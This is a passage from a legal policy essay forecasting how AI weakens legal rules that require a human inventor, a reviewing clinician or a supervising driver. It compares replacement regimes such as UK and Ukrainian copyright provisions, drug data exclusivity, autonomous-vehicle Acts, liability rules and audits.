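Competitors have a reason to check, and *Fortress Iron* gives them a way to win. But their chance comes late, especially for drugs. A generic company usually must wait four years after a new drug's approval before it can apply to sell a copy and challenge the patents. A molecule that a model proposed in 2026 might reach patients in the mid-2030s, so its inventor may not have to explain her prompts to a court before 2040. An earlier test will probably involve software or electronics, where products sell sooner. Anthropic says its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch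 before release.

The author estimates a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 a US court will void a patent claim because no human conceived it, and a 30% chance by the end of 2031. Companies could therefore collect questionable patents for a decade before learning what they are worth. Requests for prompt logs in ordinary infringement suits and patent licences in which the seller guarantees that a human conceived the invention would both be signs that the test is coming. This forecast would fail if the Patent Office or Congress required applicants to describe the AI's part under oath. Much of the gaming would then become lying, fewer patent attorneys would risk their licences for it, and more inventions would go unpatented.

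### Clinicians' approvals: erosion by protocol

The requirement for a clinician's approval is likely to weaken fastest, because state governments can loosen it without waiting for a lawsuit and companies are asking them to. Clinicians will still give approval, but for a protocol instead of each patient's case, much as happened with the defibrillator. Companies will also have increasingly strong results to show as the software's error rate falls below the break-even point for review.

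The author gives a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one state besides Utah will let software renew or issue some prescriptions before any clinician has read them. The chance that ten states will do so by the end of 2031 is about 50%. There is perhaps a 7% chance that any state will allow this for opioids or other controlled drugs by 2031, because federal drug law would be an obstacle and politicians would not want to be responsible for an overdose.

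Ordinary clinics may change more than the pilots do, and without announcing it. No rule limits how many drafts a doctor may approve in an hour. If the drafts keep improving, the time spent reviewing each one could fall from sixteen seconds to five, and the approval would still be valid.

It would count against the forecast if Utah closed its programme and no other state started one, or if the FDA ruled that such software is a device that needs its approval first. An FDA ruling might only delay the change, however, because a company that passed the review would have a stronger case in every state than any pilot could give it. Until then, the main sign will be whether Utah lets a system past the stage where doctors read every prescription, and whether it bases that decision on a published error rate.

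### Supervised driving: the label does the work

Legislatures have little reason to change who counts as the driver of a Level 2 car. Carmakers like the rule, owners accept it by pressing a button, and police need a driver to name in their reports. The author estimates a 90% chance that the user will still be the legal driver in every US state at the end of 2028, and an 80% chance at the end of 2031.

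The rule that drivers must supervise Level 2 systems will stay in force on paper while drivers pay less attention. A carmaker is gaming the rule if it keeps the Level 2 label to avoid responsibility. The sign to look for is a company that relaxes its checks on drivers' attention without changing the label.

Juries may hold makers partly liable for crashes even when a system is labeled "driver assistance." After *Benavides*, the author estimates a 60% chance that at least one more jury will do so by the end of 2028, and an 85% chance by the end of 2031. These estimates would be higher if companies settled less often. If the Eleventh Circuit reversed *Benavides*, they would be considerably lower, and makers could more safely rely on the label to avoid liability.

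Driverless taxis already fall outside the rule, since nobody in the car is driving. Private cars could follow if a maker decided that buyers would pay enough to be allowed to look away from the road. The chance that a car that does the whole driving task at full highway speed will be on sale to the public in the United States is perhaps 25% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2031. The forecast that Level 2 will last a long time would be wrong if this happened sooner and on many models, or if regulators began to classify systems by how their users behave.

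### Decisions about people: the human moves to the appeal

European and British lenders are gaining a legal way to turn down applicants without a clerk who reviews each decision only as a formality. Suppose a lender turns down 100,000 online applicants a year and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every file would take 50,000 hours, the work of about thirty people. If the lender reviews a file only when the applicant appeals, and one in a hundred does, the reviews take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's year.

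The author estimates a 65% chance that the EU will have adopted a looser exception for contracts by the end of 2028, and a 75% chance by the end of 2031. The chance that it will also have abolished the right to a human review by then is under 10%. The rule would therefore mostly survive on paper, but a growing number of decisions would fall under its exceptions and get human review only on request. How often people request a review, and how often the reviewer changes the decision, will show whether the right has any practical effect. If reviewers reverse only one refusal in a thousand, they are probably following the automated score.

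Employers in New York City are likely to keep gaming the hiring law, because rejected candidates can't see the weights that put an employer outside it. There is about a 70% chance that the city will still have the law's narrow definition at the end of 2028.

The forecast for Europe could prove wrong if the Court of Justice extended its SCHUFA reasoning to banks whose clerks did open each file, and regulators followed with large fines. Some lenders would then have people make these decisions again.

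### What could slow or reverse this

Professional bodies and unions have the clearest motive to defend human thresholds, but they have had mixed success. The Utah doctors who asked for a halt got a refusal within a day. The California Medical Association did better, sponsoring the state's law against denials by software. In 2023 and 2024, the Teamsters persuaded California's legislature to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both bills. Screenwriters used a contract instead of legislation, getting the studios to agree after their 2023 strike that AI can't count as a writer. A contractual threshold like this would survive even if courts gave prompters full copyright, at least for as long as the union can enforce it.

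Public distrust of AI is harder to direct at a particular target. Guadamuz observes that on some platforms, the better an AI video or song is, the bigger the backlash. That may keep some buyers loyal to human artists, but it also gives people who use AI another reason to hide it. Distrust probably has more effect on juries, who can punish a carmaker without knowing anything about levels of automation.

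A ruling that voided a valuable patent would scare companies into keeping records within months, but it could also weaken the rule. In 1941 the Supreme Court said that an invention had to show a "flash of creative genius", and lower courts struck down patents on that basis. Congress responded in 1952 by providing that the way an invention was made doesn't count against its patentability. An industry that had just lost a patent on a drug worth billions would ask Congress for something similar, and it could cite the many patients who need new drugs.

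Precedent suggests that a fatal error by a system nobody was reviewing does more harm to the company responsible than to the wider use of such systems. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, California suspended the company's permit, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Waymo, its main rival, kept expanding. Between 2005 and 2014, the FDA received about 72,000 reports of defibrillator failures. It responded by requiring more evidence from manufacturers before they could sell a device, but still let the devices make the diagnosis.

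A death from an unreviewed prescription would do more damage than either, because the patient would have had a doctor available and the state would have signed the contract. If one occurred before the end of 2028, the author would lower the estimated chance of ten states by 2031 from 50% to about 30%, and lower it further if the fault had harmed hundreds of people before anyone noticed.

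## Replacing the author and the inventor

If authors and inventors become hard to identify, legislatures could grant rights on some other basis, or grant none. The best choice depends on the purpose of the rights.

One aim of copyright is to get more works made. An illustrator may spend a week on a drawing that a rival can copy in a second, so without copyright the rival could undercut her. But an image generator makes a new picture for a few cents, so a rival saves almost nothing by copying an old one, and people will make such pictures whether or not anyone can own them. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this reasoning to question whether purely AI-generated works need copyright. The companies that build the generators may not need copyright in the pictures either. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025)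 lists the incentives that the US Copyright Office thought they already had, including patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software and the advantage of being first.

The argument is weaker when a work is cheap to generate but expensive to make good. A studio might spend two million dollars testing and discarding versions of a game whose code and art all came from AI, and someone who copied the finished game would avoid nearly all of that cost. But much of the money goes to choosing and arranging the material, and the studio can often get copyright in that selection and arrangement under the existing rules.

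Copyright can also honour a person. Many countries give authors moral rights, which let them insist on being named and object to mutilation of their work. British law withholds both rights from works with no human author, which makes sense because such works don't express anyone's personality. Somebody who asks an AI for a good picture and recognizes it may still deserve credit, but we can give them credit without giving them a right to stop copying. Allen won first prize at the Colorado State Fair, for example, and the prize gave him no rights in the picture.

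### Leaving AI output free to copy

The simplest replacement is to give no protection to whatever the machine contributed. This is roughly the American position, and most people who answered the British government's questions on the subject wanted it too. The main objection, raised by Guadamuz, is that it would leave much of the very profitable software industry's new code unprotected.

In Britain, this option would leave a lot of AI output protected anyway. British law gives sound recordings and films their own copyright whether or not anybody was creative, so recordings of birdsong and of AI-generated songs both have it. The producer of an AI-generated song could stop people from copying the recording but not from singing the tune. Somebody who prompted an AI to write a poem would have no copyright in it.

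### Whoever made the arrangements

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives copyright to computer-generated works, which the Act defines as works with no human author. The Act treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. The minister responsible, Lord Young, told Parliament that the Act was the first copyright law anywhere to deal with AI. The government wanted to encourage investment in products that were then expensive to make, such as weather maps and the output of expert systems.

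The best-known case is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about a coin-operated pool game. The judge held that the person who designed the game and wrote its program, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images that appeared during play.

An AI company could cite that ruling to claim its users' pictures, since it built the system. No court has decided the point, but the UK Government thinks the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. This seems the better reading for image generators. The pool game's designer decided what the table and balls looked like, and the player could only move them around, whereas the doctor's picture shows a child and an inhaler because she asked for them.

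A more basic problem is that the section covers only original works, and British courts now call a work original if it is the author's own intellectual creation and shows their "personal touch". A work without a human author can hardly meet that test. The government doubts that a court would read the section as having no effect, but it can't say what an original work by a machine would be.

In the government's consultation, 78% of the online respondents who answered the question opposed keeping the protection. That is weak evidence of public opinion, because many responses followed campaigners' templates. The lack of evidence that anyone uses the right matters more. OpenAI said it would be unaffected because it doesn't claim copyright in what its models generate. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection while continuing to monitor its use, and Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright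 and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred. Until Parliament acts, the doctor could get 50 years of copyright in Britain for a one-line request, if a court found a way around the originality problem.

### Ukraine's weaker right

Some respondents to the consultation suggested keeping protection but shortening it to between two and ten years, to match the small effort involved. Ukraine already has a separate right of this kind for AI output, because its law *On Copyright and Related Rights* defines an author as a natural person. Since January 2023, the law has protected a "non-original object generated by a computer program", which must differ from existing similar objects and be produced without a person's direct involvement.

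Protection lasts 25 years. According to *Sui Generis*, an article from AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers, the holder can be the person who started the process, the system's developer or a licensee, which invites disputes over ownership. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) reports that Ukraine's intellectual property office has registered works under the right. Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, found no landmark decisions on AI in the Ukrainian courts.

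Offering a weaker right still gives people a reason to exaggerate or hide their part. In Ukraine, according to the legal publisher Chambers, a user who makes a substantial creative contribution, which can include prompting, gets ordinary copyright for life plus 70 years, so users have a reason to overstate their contribution. A person who typed one line might get neither right, if typing counts as direct involvement but not as creative, and so has a reason to hide it.

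Mayidanyk's critique of the draft law, *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, argued that only the protection of substantial investment could justify such a right, and that the draft didn't make clear what counts as substantial. The definition in the final law doesn't mention investment. At two cents a picture, a company could generate a million logos for $20,000 and claim a 25-year right in each. It couldn't win against somebody who had never seen its logos, but that person might have to pay a lawyer to prove that.

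The European Union has tried a right based on investment. Since 1996 its members have given people who invest substantially in a database 15 years of protection, with no creativity required. When the European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, it couldn't show that Europe had produced more databases as a result. The database right is a poor precedent for a new right in pictures, which cost far less to make than databases.

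### Protecting only what a person can show they made

A stricter option would protect a work only if someone shows that a person made it. One research centre told the British government that creators should have to disclose any use of AI, and other respondents wanted AI output to be protected only if the use of AI is disclosed. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, lets authors certify their books as human-written, but the certification has no effect on copyright.

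The rule would make false copyright claims much harder if the proof were good, but most honest people don't have good proof. A novelist who deletes her drafts would lose protection, while a company with a compliance department would produce sketches for every picture. The rule would also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids countries from requiring foreign authors to complete formalities to get protection. A country could still ask for evidence in a lawsuit if the other side gives a reason to doubt the claim. This would be much less burdensome, and it is close to what the courts in Beijing and Munich did.

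### Patents without an inventor

In patent law, the easiest replacement for the inventor is the person or firm that ran the AI system. The law professor Henry Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, cites Trevor Ward's proposal to count the company using the AI as the inventor. American law doesn't allow this. AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* notes that a company can't be the main applicant for an invention that has no human inventor.

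Congress could also drop the inventor test and let anyone apply who hadn't taken the invention from somebody else. The Patent Office would then ask only whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious. One practical reason to do this, given in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), is that after a long exchange between a person and an AI system, nobody may be able to separate their contributions. Ignoring who conceived an invention would be a fairly natural extension of the 1952 rule about how inventions are made. But the Constitution lets Congress grant these rights to "Inventors", and somebody would sue over a patent with no inventor.

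Either change would let the chemist's employer honestly patent molecule 31, along with the other forty-nine on her list and a thousand more next week. Perritt points out that naming a different inventor doesn't settle whether AI inventions are obvious. That is the main question a replacement rule has to settle.

### Obvious to a chemist with a model

A patent is invalid if its invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This person is imaginary, and courts assume they know the relevant publications and have ordinary creativity. In *Everything Is Obvious*, the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that judges should also consider the technology such people use. Once inventive machines become the standard way of doing research in a field, he would replace the imaginary person with an inventive machine. Applicants would have to disclose when a machine had done an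 inventor's work, and the Patent Office would use these disclosures to identify the fields where such machines had become standard.

The Patent Office hasn't done this. Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that the Office's own AI tools apply the conventional standard, so an examiner can use AI to help judge what a chemist without AI would have found obvious. AIPPI takes a middle position, in which the imaginary person uses AI only if people in that field would be expected to. Medicinal chemists probably already are, or soon will be.

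To test molecule 31, several chemists who haven't seen the patent could each ask a common model for a molecule that binds to the protein. If molecule 31 keeps appearing, the patent would fail. The test wouldn't require the employer's logs or the inventor's testimony, and the outcome wouldn't depend on whether she used AI. A group of Swiss lawyers reached a similar conclusion by treating a public AI system as part of what was already known, so a patent can fail even if the applicant didn't use the system (Swiss Group).

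The result depends heavily on how many times the chemists may ask. If one request in fifty produces a list that includes molecule 31, the chance of seeing it is 2% with a single request but 87% with a hundred. Abbott accepts that the test needs a limit and suggests giving the machine a day. The length of each list also matters. The Supreme Court has said that trying a finite number of identified, predictable solutions can be obvious, which might cover fifty candidates but not fifty million.

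The test also requires somebody to keep a copy of the model as it stood on the filing date. The Patent Office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, and a model trained after that may have been trained on its description of molecule 31. Anybody can store an open-weight model, but AI companies retire their closed ones. Written Description (2018), a patent law blog, doubted that Abbott's standard would be more predictable than the present one, and these difficulties support that doubt.

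If it worked, though, the test would reward human insight without checking for it directly. Suppose the chemist had directed the model to an unusual pocket on the protein, and ordinary requests never produced molecule 31. The molecule would then not be obvious, and her employer would get the patent because of her contribution. An employer with better private data would get one too, since Abbott would keep the rule that unpublished data doesn't count against an applicant.

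Perritt hopes that "flashes of insight" will stay patentable because AI can't have them. He is right that an unpredictable idea is less likely to be obvious. But his claim about AI is harder to defend now that AI systems are solving famous open problems in mathematics, and patentability doesn't depend on it. If a model can't find the invention, the patent survives, whether the idea came in a flash or after ten years of work.

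### What a drug needs after somebody finds it

Abbott argues that if machines keep improving, every invention will eventually be obvious to them and no new patents will be granted. He thinks this is mostly fine, because inventions that arise in the ordinary course of research don't need a reward. He is probably right about many gadgets.

Finding the molecule for a new medicine costs less than testing it. Abbott cites the drug industry's claim that a new approval costs about $2.2 billion and takes eight years on average, largely because of clinical trials. Before AI became a concern, Roin (2009) argued in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* that the obviousness test depends on how hard an idea was to come up with, which has little to do with whether anyone will pay for trials. According to Written Description (2013), drug company executives told Roin in interviews that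 they check patentability carefully before starting trials and seldom develop a drug without strong patents. The public rarely hears about the drugs that companies drop.

Suppose trials of molecule 31 would cost $200 million and have one chance in ten of success. To break even, the employer needs a successful drug to earn about $2 billion. If it earns $300 million a year while nobody can copy it, that takes nearly seven years. If the obviousness test voided the patent because the molecule was easy to find, copies could arrive much sooner. A sensible company then wouldn't run the trials, and patients would lose a possible drug.

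Judges could avoid this by asking whether the invention needed the incentive of a patent. In 1966 the Supreme Court described the aim as separating out inventions that nobody would devise or disclose "but for the inducement of a patent". Molecule 31 fails the reproducibility test but might pass this one, if a court also counted the cost of developing it. But a court would have to estimate what companies would have done without a patent, and every applicant would say it would not have gone ahead.

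Data exclusivity is a more direct answer. For a set period after approving a new drug, the FDA doesn't let makers of copies rely on the original company's trial results. This protection doesn't require an inventor, and because it starts at approval, long trials don't shorten it. For an ordinary pill with no patent, a copier must wait five years to apply, then wait for the FDA to review the copy. On the figures above, that is perhaps six years, which is slightly too short. Biologics (drugs made from living cells) get twelve years, which would be ample.

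Congress could therefore make patents on molecules harder to get and lengthen the exclusivity for pills to, say, ten years. Patients would pay high prices during that time, as they do under a patent, but only for drugs that somebody had tested. The protection would be narrower than a patent's, because a patent can cover a family of similar molecules and data exclusivity doesn't. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) describes "super-fast followers", competitors who analyze a published invention and quickly pursue related candidates. A follower with a slightly different molecule would still have to pay for its own trials, which limits the harm to the first company. That company may also get patents on what it learns later, since some of the most important technical problems appear only during development (Quinn, 2026, *From Molecule to Medicine*).

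Prizes would separate the reward from the price altogether. A government could pay for an approved drug according to how much it improves health, and then let anyone make it. England's health service has done something similar since 2022 for two antibiotics, paying a fixed fee each year however many doses it uses. This suits antibiotics because doctors should keep new ones in reserve. For most drugs, it is hard to set the sum before anyone knows what the drug is worth, and to convince companies that a future government will pay it.

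### When nobody can own it

A company that can't get a patent or copyright can still keep its work secret. American trade secret law protects valuable information that isn't generally known if its owner takes reasonable steps to hide it. It doesn't require an author or inventor, so an AI-generated process for making a catalyst qualifies on the same terms as one a person invented. Perritt's article opens with an imaginary conversation in which an engineer hears that AI will make everything unpatentable and suggests spending less on patents and more on secrecy.

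Secrecy works well for factory processes and for software that runs on a company's own servers. It doesn't work for pictures, which are useless if nobody sees them, or for pills, because chemists can buy one and work out its structure. The public would lose a good deal if companies kept processes and software secret instead of patenting them. A patent publishes the invention and usually expires 20 years after filing, while a secret can last indefinitely. Researchers elsewhere waste money finding the same thing again, and may repeat dangerous mistakes that the company made and never reported.

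Abbott expects the harm to be limited, since a rival's machine may soon find whatever a company hides. He is right about inventions that any competent user could get from a common model, and a patent on those would add little. The harm is greatest for inventions that a standard model can't reproduce. If a company's private system makes one and no person conceived it, the present inventor test denies a patent to the kind of invention the public would most want disclosed. The company will then either hide it or falsely name an employee as the inventor.

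## Replacing the reviewer and the driver

A wrong prescription can put a patient in hospital, a kind of harm that doesn't arise when a picture has no copyright owner. If a law stops requiring a doctor to approve each prescription renewal, or a driver to watch the road, something else has to keep the error rate down and make sure that somebody pays for the harm that still happens, as the doctor or driver did, at least in theory.

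An arrangement can do one of these jobs without the other. An insurer may compensate the victims of a badly made system, while careful testing before launch doesn't compensate the few people a good system still harms.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Since 2018, American clinics have been able to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and software now called LumineticsCore reports whether it has found more than mild diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness.

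The FDA judged the software against pass marks set in advance, of 85% for catching the disease and 82.5% for correctly clearing patients without it. In a trial that enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics, it scored about 87% and 90%. The trial measured how often the software was right by comparing its results with specialist graders' separate readings of more detailed images of the same eyes, whereas Utah's staged review of prescriptions mostly measures how often doctors agree with the system.

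The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic is still responsible for its own part, such as referring patients who test positive. This division is easy to apply because the software has one narrow task. Liability for a prescription renewal would be harder to divide, since an error could come from the software, an old record or the patient's answers.

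### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a similar arrangement for cars. To get permission, a company has to show that its car can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places where it will drive itself. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car can't pass, however well it drives, because it relies on a person to monitor it.

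The transport minister decides whether the car is safe enough, using a statement of safety principles that Parliament has to approve. The principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

Each authorised car must then have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for keeping it up to the standard. The company needs a good reputation and sound finances. If the car will travel with nobody on board who can take control, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

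While a car drives itself, anyone in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives. UK Parliament made exceptions for people who ignore a request to take over until the time allowed has run out, and for those who tamper with the car to use the system where it isn't authorised. A drunk user-in-charge still breaks the law. But the doctor who got four seconds' warning of a stalled truck would be safe from prosecution, because the Act requires a car to give people enough time to take over, and to keep driving safely during that time.

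The choice of standard matters because the average driver is worse than a careful one. If people who are drunk, tired or on the phone drove 5% of the miles and caused 40% of the serious crashes, everybody else would have 37% fewer serious crashes per mile than the average. A system that had 30% fewer than the average would still be worse than those careful drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. A reduction that large would be better than both the average driver and the careful drivers in this example.

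The draft has ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with pedestrians, but no numerical target. The Department argues that early trials will produce too little data to test against one. This is clearly right for deaths, because Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than average. A thousand cars each covering 50,000 miles a year would need twelve years.

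The argument is weaker for the yearly fleet-wide report that the Act also requires. Serious injuries are nearly twenty times as common as deaths, so if the same thousand cars caused none, a year's data could be enough to establish that they were no worse than average. The government could authorise cars based on how they behave and still set a numerical target for them to meet later.

Most of this system is not yet in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but Uber and the British company Wayve didn't use it when they launched London's first robotaxi service in September. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary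 private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver sits in each one and remains legally responsible. At the time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit.

As long as both routes exist, a company can choose to keep a human driver, much as a carmaker can choose to sell its system as Level 2. Britain is making it harder to do this while marketing the vehicle as self-driving. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict the terms companies can use to market automated vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

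### Germany keeps somebody on call

Germany has allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas since 2021, on condition that a human "technical supervisor" can reach them remotely. The German parliament's research service describes the role in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the car stops in a safe place, turns on its hazard lights and proposes a way round, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also switch off the self-driving system at any time, and the car then brings itself to a safe stop. The car must in turn check the supervisor's orders and refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger somebody.

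The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road, because the car must be able to drive without constant monitoring. The car calls the supervisor when it reaches its limits. The evidence on when review helps suggests that people are most useful in such doubtful cases, but the car won't call about a danger it hasn't detected.

German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault in a crash unless the driver proves otherwise. It doesn't presume this of the supervisor, who is liable only for a careless breach of duty. Victims seldom need to sue the supervisor, because the car's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it, is liable without being at fault, even if a technical defect caused the crash. Every car must also be insured, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The research service thinks the hardest remaining problem is how insurers and manufacturers should divide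 the cost.

British law gives the operator general responsibility for problems on a journey but doesn't require one identifiable person who can stop each car. The German rule seems better for rare emergencies, though it would become an empty formality if one supervisor had to look after hundreds of cars.

### Tickets and lawsuits for the company

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, a state law called AB 1777 has let officers issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an apparent traffic violation, according to the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, Groveman, speaking for the DMV, says notices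 go to the manufacturer because that is who can correct the car's behaviour.

A notice under AB 1777 isn't a fine, and critics complain that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives one, according to the trucking publication Land Line. The DMV's regulations partly address this. The department investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). This could work better than a ticket because a software update can change every car in the fleet, while a ticket at most makes one driver more careful. But that depends on whether the DMV is willing to act on minor violations.

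The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to sue. It covers products, including software and AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording excluded products first sold on that day, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff one day earlier. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product regardless of fault, and the law firm Covington (2025) notes that this includes psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists two changes that matter particularly for AI. Courts can presume in some cases that a product was defective or caused the damage, and claimants have a right to obtain evidence.

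The directive wouldn't help the applicant in Frankfurt whose bank refused a loan, because it doesn't count financial loss or discrimination alone as damage.

### One crash under three rules

A driverless taxi approaches a crossing where a woman is crouching to pick up shopping she has dropped. The system mistakes her for a pile of bags, brakes too late and breaks her leg. An attentive driver would have stopped in time. But the company's taxis drove 100 million miles last year and injured 20 people, while human drivers would have injured 100 over the same distance.

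Under a fault rule, she has to show that somebody was careless. The victims in *Benavides* could point to a driver who was reaching for his phone, but nobody was driving this car. She would have to show that the company was careless in designing or testing it, and the company would reply that it had tested for years and cut injuries by 80%. Ryan Abbott, who proposed the inventive machine standard for patents, has suggested comparing what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done, and she would win under that version of the rule.

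Under a defect rule, the company's care doesn't matter, but she has to show that something was wrong with the car. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so she would need experts to study the software and propose a better design. Under the EU directive, the test is whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The fleet's good record is relevant, but people are surely entitled to expect a car to stop for somebody on a crossing. If she proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, the court presumes that the car was defective.

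Under strict liability, such as a car keeper's in Germany, the victim only has to show that the car's operation injured her. Britain comes close to this. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. But as of June, the government had not listed any vehicle under the Act (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

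The rules also differ in whether the company has a reason to fix the flaw. Suppose 5 of the 20 injured people were crouching or lying down, each injury costs $500,000 to compensate, and better software for such cases would cost $1 million a year. Under strict liability, the fix saves $2.5 million in compensation, so the company makes it. If only one victim in five can prove fault or a defect, the fix saves only $500,000, so leaving the flaw alone is cheaper.

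Strict liability can also discourage systems that are safer than human drivers. The company would pay $10 million for its 20 injuries, or 10 cents a mile. If human drivers pay only when the victim can prove fault, and half of their 100 victims can, they pay 25 cents a mile, so the taxis still have the advantage. But a fleet that injured 80 people would pay 40 cents a mile and might lose out to human drivers, even though they injure more people. The best solution is to apply the same rule to taxis and human drivers. Germany already does, since a car's keeper is strictly liable whoever or whatever is driving.

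### Checking less, more carefully

Liability gives companies a reason to reduce errors, but somebody still has to find them. A doctor who spends sixteen seconds on each of 40,000 renewals needs about 178 hours. In the same time she could spend fifteen minutes on each of 711 renewals picked at random, reading the full record and making her own decision before looking at the system's. If 1% of the renewals were wrong, she would probably find about seven of them, which is enough to estimate the error rate and learn what went wrong.

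An audit like this replaces the doctor's medical judgement as a check on the system, but it doesn't protect patients outside the sample. It is also poor at finding rare errors. A mistake that affects one renewal in 10,000 has only about a 7% chance of appearing among the 711. Auditors would need to add a second sample of cases that look risky, such as renewals for patients on blood thinners.

Incident reporting covers more of the rare errors, because patients, pharmacists and police see cases that the auditors didn't pick. It replaces another part of the reviewer's job, which is to notice that something is wrong and tell somebody who can stop it. Companies will be tempted to report too little. According to California's DMV, Cruise at first showed officials only part of the video of its 2023 crash. In Britain, destroying safety information to keep it from the government is punishable by up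 to five years in prison. A separate offence applies if missing information would have revealed a danger that later kills or seriously injures somebody.

Under compulsory insurance, an insurer rather than the professional pays for a system's mistakes. This may also reduce errors, because the insurer will want to see the system's record before setting a price.

The power to withdraw permission replaces the doctor's power to refuse a bad draft and the medical board's power to suspend a bad doctor. Under the British Act, the minister can suspend a car's authorisation without the company's agreement after a single traffic violation, and can also suspend it temporarily on suspicion. This power is much stronger than the power to suspend one doctor because it can stop every copy of the system on the same day, so a regulator may hesitate to use it once thousands of people depend on the system.

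Regulators also have to keep permissions current as software changes. In October 2026 the British government accepted a commission's view that regulators should monitor medical AI throughout its use and rely less on a single assessment, according to *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) from the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain. The MHRA promised draft guidance on updates by December.

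### Nobody there to refuse

All of these measures work before or after the event, so when the system makes a mistake, nobody on the spot can stop it. Taxi drivers also do more than drive. They can, for example, take a passenger who collapses to hospital. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found no convincing plans for protecting passengers in a medical emergency or an assault, and the committee heard that driverless cars interact poorly with the emergency services.

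Part of the reply is that a person who never refuses isn't protecting anyone. Cigna's doctors had the power to approve every claim they rejected at 1.2 seconds each. A system that must refer unusual cases to somebody with time to think may lead to more real refusals than relying on a doctor with forty drafts to clear. In Germany, a passenger can also switch off the self-driving system from inside the car. But a person can notice an unusual case that the system fails to refer. Where a single error can kill, as with opioids, there is a strong case for still requiring a doctor's approval and limiting how many approvals she may give in an hour.

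### Who gets hurt, and who pays

An average can improve while some people become worse off. A driverless fleet could halve injuries overall and still hit more wheelchair users than human drivers do, and wheelchair users are such a small share of the total that the average would hardly change. The British draft says cars should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users but doesn't define "disproportionate". Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all show large reductions in injury crashes, but they don't show how children or disabled people fare. The London committee also doubted that results from American cities would carry over to London's streets.

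Regulators can deal with some of an AI system's blind spots before launch. They can make a company's software approach a wheelchair on a dark, wet crossing ten thousand times in simulation and repeat a few dozen of the cases on a track, which they couldn't ask ten thousand human drivers to do. They can also require companies to report injuries by group, although reliable numbers for small groups will take years. Human drivers and doctors have blind spots too, but unlike software, they can't all be corrected with one update.

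Companies can also go bankrupt or try to escape liability by contract. A start-up's funding usually runs out before a doctor's career would end, and Doctronic's posted terms tried to exclude malpractice claims. According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies in the EU can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability for defective software. Compulsory insurance pays victims even if the company no longer exists. The British Act also sets requirements for a company's finances, and one of its schedules includes a procedure for withdrawing authorisation when the responsible company no longer exists, after which owners might have to drive their cars themselves.

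Contracts between businesses are harder to regulate. The EU directive protects the injured person, but it doesn't stop a software company from requiring a clinic to reimburse it for every claim. A small clinic may have no choice but to sign, and may then pass the cost on to the doctor whose name is on the prescriptions. A regulator could forbid such clauses as a condition of authorisation. Utah did this in part when it barred Nolla from disclaiming liability for its AI's outputs.
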